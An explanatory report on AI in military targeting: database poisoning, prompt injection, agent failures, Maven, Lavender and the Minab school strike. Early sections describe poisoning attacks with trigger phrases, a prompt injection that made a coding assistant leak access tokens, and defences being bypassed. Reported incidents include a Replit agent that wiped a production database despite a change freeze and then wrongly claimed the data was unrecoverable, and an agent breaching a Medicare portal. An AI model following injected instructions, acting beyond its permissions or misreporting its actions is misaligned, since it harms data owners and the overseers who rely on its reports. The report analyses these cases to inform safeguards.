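In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked systems in which a language model answers questions using documents fetched from a database. They chose questions and a wrong answer for each, then added five texts per question to collections of millions. Each text had one part that made the search software likely to fetch it and another that supported the wrong answer. In about 90% of the attacks, the model gave the chosen wrong answer. Five texts per question were enough because the model receives only the few documents the search returns.

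Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning during training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They mixed documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random words into the training text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the phrase, although the largest had trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment does not establish that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to mislabel missile sites. But it does undermine the idea that a huge training set dilutes the effect of a few poisoned documents.

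A classified network keeps most outsiders from editing the database, but foreign armies write much of what an intelligence service collects. They can send false messages that they expect the NSA to intercept, or publish false articles, which would reach the database through MARS's public sources. Armies have long used inflatable tanks to fool photographers in the same way. Comparing the text with recent images helps, unless the adversary has also staged what the images show.

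In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. A captured manual could contain an instruction in white letters for any AI system to list the site as a hospital. Models often fail to distinguish the material they should analyse from the instructions they should obey, because both reach them as text.

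*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), by the security company General Analysis, demonstrates such an attack on a database. The company's researchers built a customer-support application and submitted a ticket containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. A developer then asked the assistant only to show the latest tickets. The assistant had wide access to the database through the Model Context Protocol, which the DIA is also adopting. Following the ticket's instructions, it read a private table of access tokens and copied them into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

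Filters catch some of these attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their methods to each defence and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but an agency would be unwise to rely on that to protect its target database. A successful injection can do much less harm if the model that reads foreign documents cannot change records or send data out.

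### When agents delete data or get in uninvited

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and described what happened in posts on X. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands that wiped the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried a rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

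Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation, which the agent could fail to follow. If the agent had not had a password for the production database, it could not have deleted the records even if it ignored the instruction.

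An agent may also enter a system without permission. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Lemkin noticed the missing data quickly because the application stopped working properly, but an intruder that only reads data leaves everything in place, so the owner may not notice for months unless someone examines the access logs.

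Neither incident involved a military database, and neither shows how often agents fail in general. People make the same mistakes. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted most of its production database while trying to fix a fault. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the regular backups had been failing unnoticed. Staff restored the service from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, and the company lost the changes made since.

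### Which safeguards help

Limited permissions would probably have prevented the Replit deletion and reduced the damage in General Analysis's attack. MARS is due to have access controls for individual users and devices, according to Defense One, and DefenseScoop reports that the DIA tags and encrypts its data so that central policies determine who sees what. But an agent that inherits all the access of the officer using it could have far more than it needs, such as access to two thousand tables for a task that requires two. In Kinney's chain of agents, an agent without access to a file could ask one that has it. Permissions also would not stop an authorised program from entering a false label.

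Dates help with false labels, but each record needs at least two, one for the latest evidence about the site and one for the latest edit to the entry. If a record has only the edit date, a program that corrects the spelling of "depot" makes a seven-year-old judgment look new.

A version history keeps every earlier state of a record, so staff can undo a bad change. It works less well once the change has spread. Suppose the software mislabels a food warehouse on Monday and an analyst reverses the change on Thursday. A planner who exported a target list on Tuesday still has the false label. The history would also have to record who received the false label, so that the agency could send them the correction.

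Kinney bases the level of human supervision on whether an action can be reversed. He told a conference in August 2026 that a person could supervise on the loop in some areas, but that for irreversible actions such as strikes "you always have a human in the loop", according to DefenseScoop. That rule is sensible for an agent that fires or deletes, but harder to apply to one that edits records. Changing "warehouse" to "missile depot" takes a second to undo, but it could lead someone to bomb the warehouse before the error is corrected. The person approving that strike would be relying on an edit that nobody had to approve.

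A second approver could review such edits first, but at ten minutes each, the 5,040 alerts in the example would take one person about 21 working weeks. Under pressure, the approver will start to approve edits without checking them properly, and the results will move closer to those of letting the AI write directly to the database. Another AI model could approve edits faster, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first, especially if it reads the same poisoned document. It would make sense to reserve human approval for deletions, grants of access, and any change that relabels a civilian site as military.

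Agencies can also watch agents for odd behaviour. Michelle Aten, the chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wants continuous monitoring so that staff can withdraw an agent that misbehaves, repair it and put it back to work, according to GovCIO's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*. Monitoring might catch an agent that suddenly deletes a thousand records, but it will probably miss one that adds a few false, plausible labels a day, because adding labels is part of its normal work.

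In case all this fails, the agency needs backups that the agent cannot reach and that staff have practised restoring. GitLab had several backup methods and discovered during the emergency that they did not work. Lemkin might have given up on a rollback that worked. Backups also cannot make leaked data secret again, which is a good reason to be stricter about read access than about write access.

### The danger of keeping MIDB

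Delaying MARS out of caution also keeps MIDB, which has errors of its own, in use for longer. GAO reported that the DIA planned only limited software improvements to MIDB during the transition, which made sense for a system that would soon be retired. The longer MARS takes, the less sense that plan makes. Valuable information can also remain outside the official record. According to Harici, an analyst had noted the changes around Minab in a separate tool, but the tool was not connected to the official targeting database and the information never reached commanders.

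The DIA may also struggle to build the replacement safely. Its chief information officer, E. P. Mathew, said the agency had lost about 22% of its specialised network and software engineers in a recent workforce reduction, according to DefenseScoop. These engineers would set an agent's permissions and test the backups. With fewer of them, the transition is more likely to be slow, and rushing it would be more dangerous.

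Imperfect software is still worth using. In the example, a detector paired with a fairly careful reviewer cuts the number of wrong records from 3,460 to about 600, and the detector doesn't need permission to change records. An agency could start using one while MIDB is still running by attaching its alerts to the old records. Letting software change records directly requires much stronger evidence, including its false-positive rate on ordinary sites.

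This distinction is hardest to maintain in war. If armies scatter and 10% of the sites change use within weeks, 10,000 records will be wrong, and no team of reviewers will catch up. Letting the AI write directly to the database would leave only about 2,800 wrong, so commanders would have a good argument for allowing it. But 1,800 of those would be new mistakes made by the AI, some of them in records of places where civilians live or work.

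One compromise is to let an unreviewed alert put a strike on hold but never make a site eligible for attack. The detector could then stop a strike on a depot that may have become a food warehouse, but a person would have to check the evidence before anyone treated a food warehouse as a depot. An enemy could exploit this rule by painting a red cross on a real depot, so a person would need enough time to look at the site again and the authority to lift the hold.

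## How does an AI targeting system turn data into targets?

A wrong entry in a military database is dangerous mainly when someone uses it to plan a strike. American planners increasingly plan strikes from such databases with the Maven Smart System, software that shows database records, drone video and intercepted signals on one map and lets a user order an attack from the same screen. In Gaza, the Israeli army has used two programs, the Gospel and Lavender, to help draw up target lists of buildings and people.

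### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and nobody ever looked at the footage from some drones that recorded around the clock. Engineers trained computer vision software to pick out vehicles and people so that analysts would know where to look. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. The data-analysis company Palantir replaced it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

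The name "Maven" now refers to both the vision models, which Project Maven still develops, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform, which combines the models' detections with much other information. News reports often don't specify which one they are describing, so readers can easily mistake a vision model's accuracy at spotting tanks for the accuracy of the whole system.

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five US commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official told a conference that the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so many of its users probably never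 choose a target.

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year in September. That status gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that the change is complete. It has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management system in the 2027 fiscal year.

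### From data feeds to a strike order

By 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to Maven, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Targeting draws on sources such as drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and documents. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* adds the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases and, probably, social media, where people may post about troops passing their homes. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, says people used to spend 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

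Vision models search the images next. A detected object appears on the screen in a yellow box, and an analyst can confirm or correct its label. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

Maven then puts everything on one map. For the compound in the earlier example, the map might show a truck, an intercepted call from nearby and the database entry "missile depot", all in the same place. An analyst can see in seconds what once took hours to assemble. But if the vision model can't distinguish a truck carrying missiles from one carrying rice, and the call was unrelated to missiles, the database entry is still the only evidence that the compound is a missile depot.

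*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that users can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Palantir and the Pentagon have not published the ranking method, which could matter a great deal. If a program multiplied a target's importance by the probability that its label is right, a command post worth 10 points with a 40% probability would score 4, and a truck park worth 3 points with a 95% probability would score 2.85. The command post would rank first even though its label is probably wrong. This would be a very bad way to choose what to bomb, though it may be sensible for deciding what to investigate.

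For each target, another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack it. In Pentagon demonstrations, the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that the recommendations also take account of weapon stockpiles and past performance.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, and intelligence staff keep "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. But Maven shortens at least some stages of the targeting cycle, according to Defense One. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Those transfers were slow and people could miscopy coordinates, but they also gave several people a chance to notice signs of a mistake, such as a playground at a supposed depot.

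After a strike, Maven's users watch the site through drones or satellites. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. This assessment establishes whether the bomb destroyed the building, but finding out whether it was the right building usually takes investigators, witnesses and records. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database, while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work.

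### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By 11 March the total had reached 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reported that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. After 38 days the American total was over 13,000.

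A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone took to approve each one. Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, and could have spent weeks on a fixed site such as an air base. They had much less time for targets that appeared once the fighting began. The average fell to about 410 a day over the next eleven days and about 290 a day after that, which is still a lot to check. The pace depended not only on Maven but also on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach.

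The military's main argument for Maven is that speed saves lives on its own side. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and if the US destroys it, it cannot fire again at a base or a city. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, one person familiar with the campaign said the AI tools had reduced Iran's ability to strike back.

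The argument about precision is also reasonable. An analyst who no longer spends 97% of the day collecting data could use the time to check whether a building is still a depot. Maven can show nearby civilians and friendly troops on the same map as the target. Someone who can compare every available weapon might also choose a smaller one.

The best-known evidence, however, is about productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise cannot show how many real buildings the smaller team would have misidentified. A team of 20 is also less likely to include someone who knows the neighbourhood.

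Commanders may not use the time they save to check targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told Bloomberg (2026) that he worried "Type A" officers would make more decisions instead of better ones, and questioned whether a commander with a thousand targets would have the right ones.

If a military carries out ten times as many strikes and halves the share that are mistaken, each strike is less likely to hit the wrong place, but the military still hits five times as many wrong places. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra strikes achieve and whether they shorten the war.

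### What did Claude do in Maven?

The Pentagon began integrating Claude, Anthropic's language model, into Maven in late 2024. It kept using Claude in Iran even though President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to stop using it in a dispute over contract terms. Reports disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets, and CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model.

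Two people familiar with the system told The Washington Post that during the planning Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among Claude's uses, along with intelligence assessments and simulated battles. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate and rank target lists.

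Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. The New York Times, as relayed by Futurism, reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an add-on that did not directly recommend targets but helped Maven's other parts work together. It points out that Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models existed. That is good evidence that Maven can run without Claude, but it doesn't establish what Claude did after Palantir added it. Kevin Baker went further in a Guardian essay reposted by Palestina Komitee, arguing that the obsession with Claude distracts from Maven itself.

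Palantir's tools would allow either role. According to CSIS, one lets users ask questions about documents they upload, and another provides assistants that use an organisation's own data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models could also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help develop courses of action.

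The reports may partly describe the same thing in different ways. Suppose an officer types, "List the missile sites near the coast by importance." Claude could turn the request into a database search and leave the scoring to older software, or it could read the intelligence reports and rank the sites itself. The officer would see a ranked list either way, and might well say that Maven and Claude had suggested the targets. But if Claude did the ranking, a fact it invented or a doubt it left out of a summary could move a site up the list.

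Maven's logs might show which of these happened, if they record each request and answer. Anthropic apparently can't determine which it was. The Next Web (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company doesn't know exactly how the military used its models, although he thought a human had made the final decision.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people. The Israeli military has said the Gospel uses AI to extract up-to-date intelligence quickly and gives a recommendation to an analyst, who makes a separate identification. The exact data it uses is not public. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day.

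Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. According to them, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for similar characteristics in everyone else. It rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

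Abraham also cites a book in which the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious signs include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used such signs, the war would have made it less reliable, because bombing forced a large share of Gaza's civilians to move, and many lost or shared their phones.

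Ratings become a target list only when someone chooses a threshold. The officers said the threshold changed, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative added police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists.

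The remaining 10% is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. Responsible Statecraft calls it a false-positive rate, but that term means the share of harmless people who are flagged. If Lavender had flagged 10% of all harmless residents, its list would have had well over 200,000 names. On a list of 37,000, a 10% error rate means about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, or roughly 0.16% of the harmless population. That false-positive rate is close to the 0.18% of the first version of the NSA's SKYNET program. Lavender's lists were far more accurate than SKYNET's would have been, because a much larger share of the people Lavender searched were militants.

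The 10% error rate is also an average, and the rate is likely to be higher among names just above the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and a looser one gives 37,000, 10% of them wrong. The first list contains 1,000 mistakes and the second 3,700, so 2,700 of the 17,000 added names are wrong, or about 16%. An officer who knows only the average will trust those added names too much.

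According to Abraham's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. A team of 20 could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in about eight weeks, which is feasible for a large army. Even if the name was correct, the strike could still go wrong, because the army had to find the person. The officers said that other software signalled when a target had entered his family home, and that the target had sometimes left before the bomb fell.

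The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender does. The two accounts of how targets were checked could both be accurate, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. The officers are anonymous, and Israel has not published the records that would show how long reviews took or how many names reviewers rejected.

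Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that systems like these essentially automate targeting, though they don't meet the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon.

### How accurate is Maven?

According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Vision models have since improved so much that these figures are a poor guide to today's system, but the Pentagon does not seem to have released newer ones. The first models were worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* as putting their accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

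None of these figures separates missed targets from false alarms, and even a correct detection can lead to the wrong person. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

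### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia more deadly?

Shabibi's article, published in November 2026 by the monitoring group Airwars, is a rare attempt to measure what happened to civilians after US forces began using Maven's AI in Somalia in December 2017. It compares strikes there in the two years before and after that date. Airwars compiles its records from US military statements, local and international news, photographs, social media and internal documents, according to The Intercept (2020). The records include strikes attributed to US forces without official confirmation.

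| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled largely because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for around 35 of the 54 extra deaths. Maven might have led to some of those additional strikes, since the Pentagon built it to find more targets more quickly.

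The other 19 deaths reflect the higher number killed per strike, but the counts are so small that one or two very deadly attacks could account for the increase. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly a quarter of the time.

Changes in strike policy are an even bigger problem for the comparison. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per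 strike without AI.

The analysis therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the new policy. Bot Mutiny quotes its acknowledgement that significant conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The results still count against confident claims that Maven made targeting safer for civilians. In its reply, Palantir called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of that reply includes no figures to support this.

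A better analysis would start in April 2017, when the looser rules were already in force, and compare the months before and after Maven arrived. That would remove much of the effect of the policy change, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count. The Pentagon could do better still by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and under the same rules. It would also have to account for how difficult the targets were, because commanders may have used Maven mainly for targets that people could not find by themselves.

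## Why did the United States strike a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a naval base, and the American target database still listed it as part of the base. The mistake closely resembles the invented example of the missile depot that a food wholesaler had taken over. People disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike. The Pentagon does not seem to have published its investigation, so much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

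### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) pieces together the morning of the strike from interviews, video and satellite images. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab called parents and asked them to pick up their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father left with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

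A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower storey, and many children died when the second hit the storey above, where they had moved. The Associated Press could not confirm how many missiles hit the building. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran is not known to have.

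Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, the group that compiled the Somalia figures, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The prosecutor's figure includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. Iranian state media have reported 168 deaths. The UN human rights chief used that number for pupils, teachers and other staff together (OHCHR, 2026), while CNN reported 168 children plus 14 adults. In March, Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeated that figure. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because others can check its names one by one, and the prosecutor's count is very close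 to it.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. About a decade before the war, Iran fenced off one of the base's buildings and turned it into a school, though the Associated Press judged that the school was still inside the larger compound's walls. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer show that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. It also had its own website. In 2022, new walls separated another building, now a medical clinic, from the base.

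An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

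Officers at Central Command then worked out the missile's coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated data. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The entrances and the play area had already appeared by then, so newer pictures might not have been enough unless someone also compared them with older ones or questioned why a naval base had a play area.

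There were still several chances to catch the mistake. Reviewers normally recheck a planned target in the last day or two before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can have computer vision software compare old and new images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that at Minab. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

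The planning software had alerts that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Sources told Cohen, who covered the strike for CNN, that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

### Analysts' mistakes

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who study satellite photographs and build target lists. They said the analysts missed subtle changes at the site and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

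That article appeared in March, and later reporting has complicated its account. At least one analyst did recognise the change, but nobody corrected the official record. The 2019 note went no further, and each time somebody reviewed the site, they left the entry unchanged.

Without those failures, the United States almost certainly would not have aimed at the building. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have taken it off the list if they had known it was a school. The United States would probably still have attacked the base, and some children might have died because the school was so close.

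Still, blaming the analysts explains only how the wrong entry got into the database. Any database of thousands of sites will contain some wrong entries, so the military has later checks, but none of them stopped this one.

### Unconnected databases and missing staff

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, which she argues is deeply flawed whether or not it uses AI. She compares Minab with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015 US forces hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 they misidentified a group in Kabul and killed ten civilians. She also cites researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

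The Pentagon had been trying to reduce such mistakes. In 2022 it adopted a plan for preventing civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry out the plan, by Crootof's count. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* puts the programme at 200 people, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Under Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the Pentagon cut most of the programme. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and only a handful of posts came back during the operations in Iran. Wes Bryant, who had led the centre's assessments of civilian harm, said the cuts ended its work on updating the no-strike lists.

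The cuts cannot have caused the original error, because the analyst's note went astray in 2019 and the entry stayed wrong while the programme was growing. Bryant, who joined in 2024, said that while he worked at the Pentagon, people there knew the no-strike lists were out of date. The old team might also have missed the school in Minab. But ten people whose job is to identify civilians near a target are more likely to find a school than one person is, so the cuts probably made the strike more likely.

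The unconnected databases and the optional vetting are stronger evidence for Crootof's view. If the 2019 note had reached the target database, or if commanders had been required to vet every target properly, the strike would very probably not have happened. Both weaknesses predate the Trump administration's cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people for the work. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

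### AI and the rush for targets

Reports disagree about AI's role. In the spring, Just Security wrote that the military's inquiry was considering whether an AI-assisted mapping system had made the error, but that officials thought this unlikely. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, says an internal report denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the nearly finished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

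These accounts can all be true. People could have relied on software too much even if it did not mislabel the building. Suppose Maven showed the old database entry alongside a thousand others, with coordinates and a recommended weapon. Officers could easily have assumed that somebody had checked an entry that was ready to use. The published accounts of the investigation do not specify which tool people relied on or at what stage, so it is not known whether anything like this happened.

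AI probably didn't put the site on the target list. Albergotti's sources thought it likely that Central Command had listed the compound long before, as a fixed target for a possible war. Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so planners would have had reason to consider a naval base there with or without Maven. The United States might well have fired at the same coordinates if it had planned the war without AI.

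Without Maven, however, planners would probably have had to choose far fewer than 1,000 targets for the first day, and they might have left Minab for later unless they considered the base urgent. Iran closed its schools about half an hour after the first bombs fell on Tehran, so a strike on the second day would probably have hit an empty building.

Speed could also explain why nobody acted on the warnings about old intelligence. But the United States chose when to start the war, and 25 senators pointed out in a letter that the administration had spent weeks planning it (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). If rechecking each of 1,000 targets took two hours, the job would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. The US military could have managed that, so the rush looks more like a decision by commanders than an unavoidable effect of the software.

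If the commanders had heeded the warnings and sent the entry back for checking, a web search would probably have revealed the school. Their decision to go ahead was therefore one of the most important causes of the strike. AI may have encouraged that decision by making so many targets available at once, but there is little evidence for this so far, and the Pentagon has not released its findings.

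### What the Pentagon has admitted

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 10 March the White House said the Pentagon would release its full report and that Trump would accept the findings, according to Dawn's *US Department of War will release full investigation into Minab school killing* (2026). News organisations soon reported a preliminary finding that US forces were responsible. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said publicly that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). In June Trump said that nobody had done it on purpose, and also that he did not think the United States had done it.

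A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings in April, but Central Command held on to them. A US official told Cohen that the command needed to look further into failures going back years. Cohen's sources also said the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. In the meantime, only a few officers could see the interviews with the people involved, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used them to avoid the same mistake.

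The 25 senators asked for the complete report and a prevention plan by 20 July. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and it had apparently not come out by early December. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

On 17 September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than proof in a criminal trial. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile but not a misidentified target. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission citing civil society groups that considered verification failures, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

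The mission nonetheless called this reckless rather than merely negligent. In its view, the school was clearly identifiable, nobody had used it for military purposes, and the United States attacked while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The United States had not answered the mission's three letters, so the investigators worked mainly from interviews, images, munitions analysis and Iranian statements, and had little direct evidence of what American commanders knew. If CNN's sources are right that warnings were bypassed, that would support the finding of recklessness.

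AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, somebody had probably considered this particular place shortly before the attack. That does not fit well with the other accounts. Officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to reporters spoke of an old entry for a naval base that nobody had updated.

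### More AI or less?

Some targeting experts have concluded from the strike that the military should connect its databases and use more AI. Software could compare every target record with public sources such as Google Maps and send any contradictions to a person. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since moved in this direction by announcing a programme for AI agents.

Such a check would have had a good chance of working at Minab, because AI is good at searching large numbers of scattered records. A language model that reads Persian could search for what is at each set of coordinates and find a school's website overnight. With access to the separate tool, it could also have found the analyst's 2019 note. People had the necessary information for seven years but did not get it to the officers who needed it.

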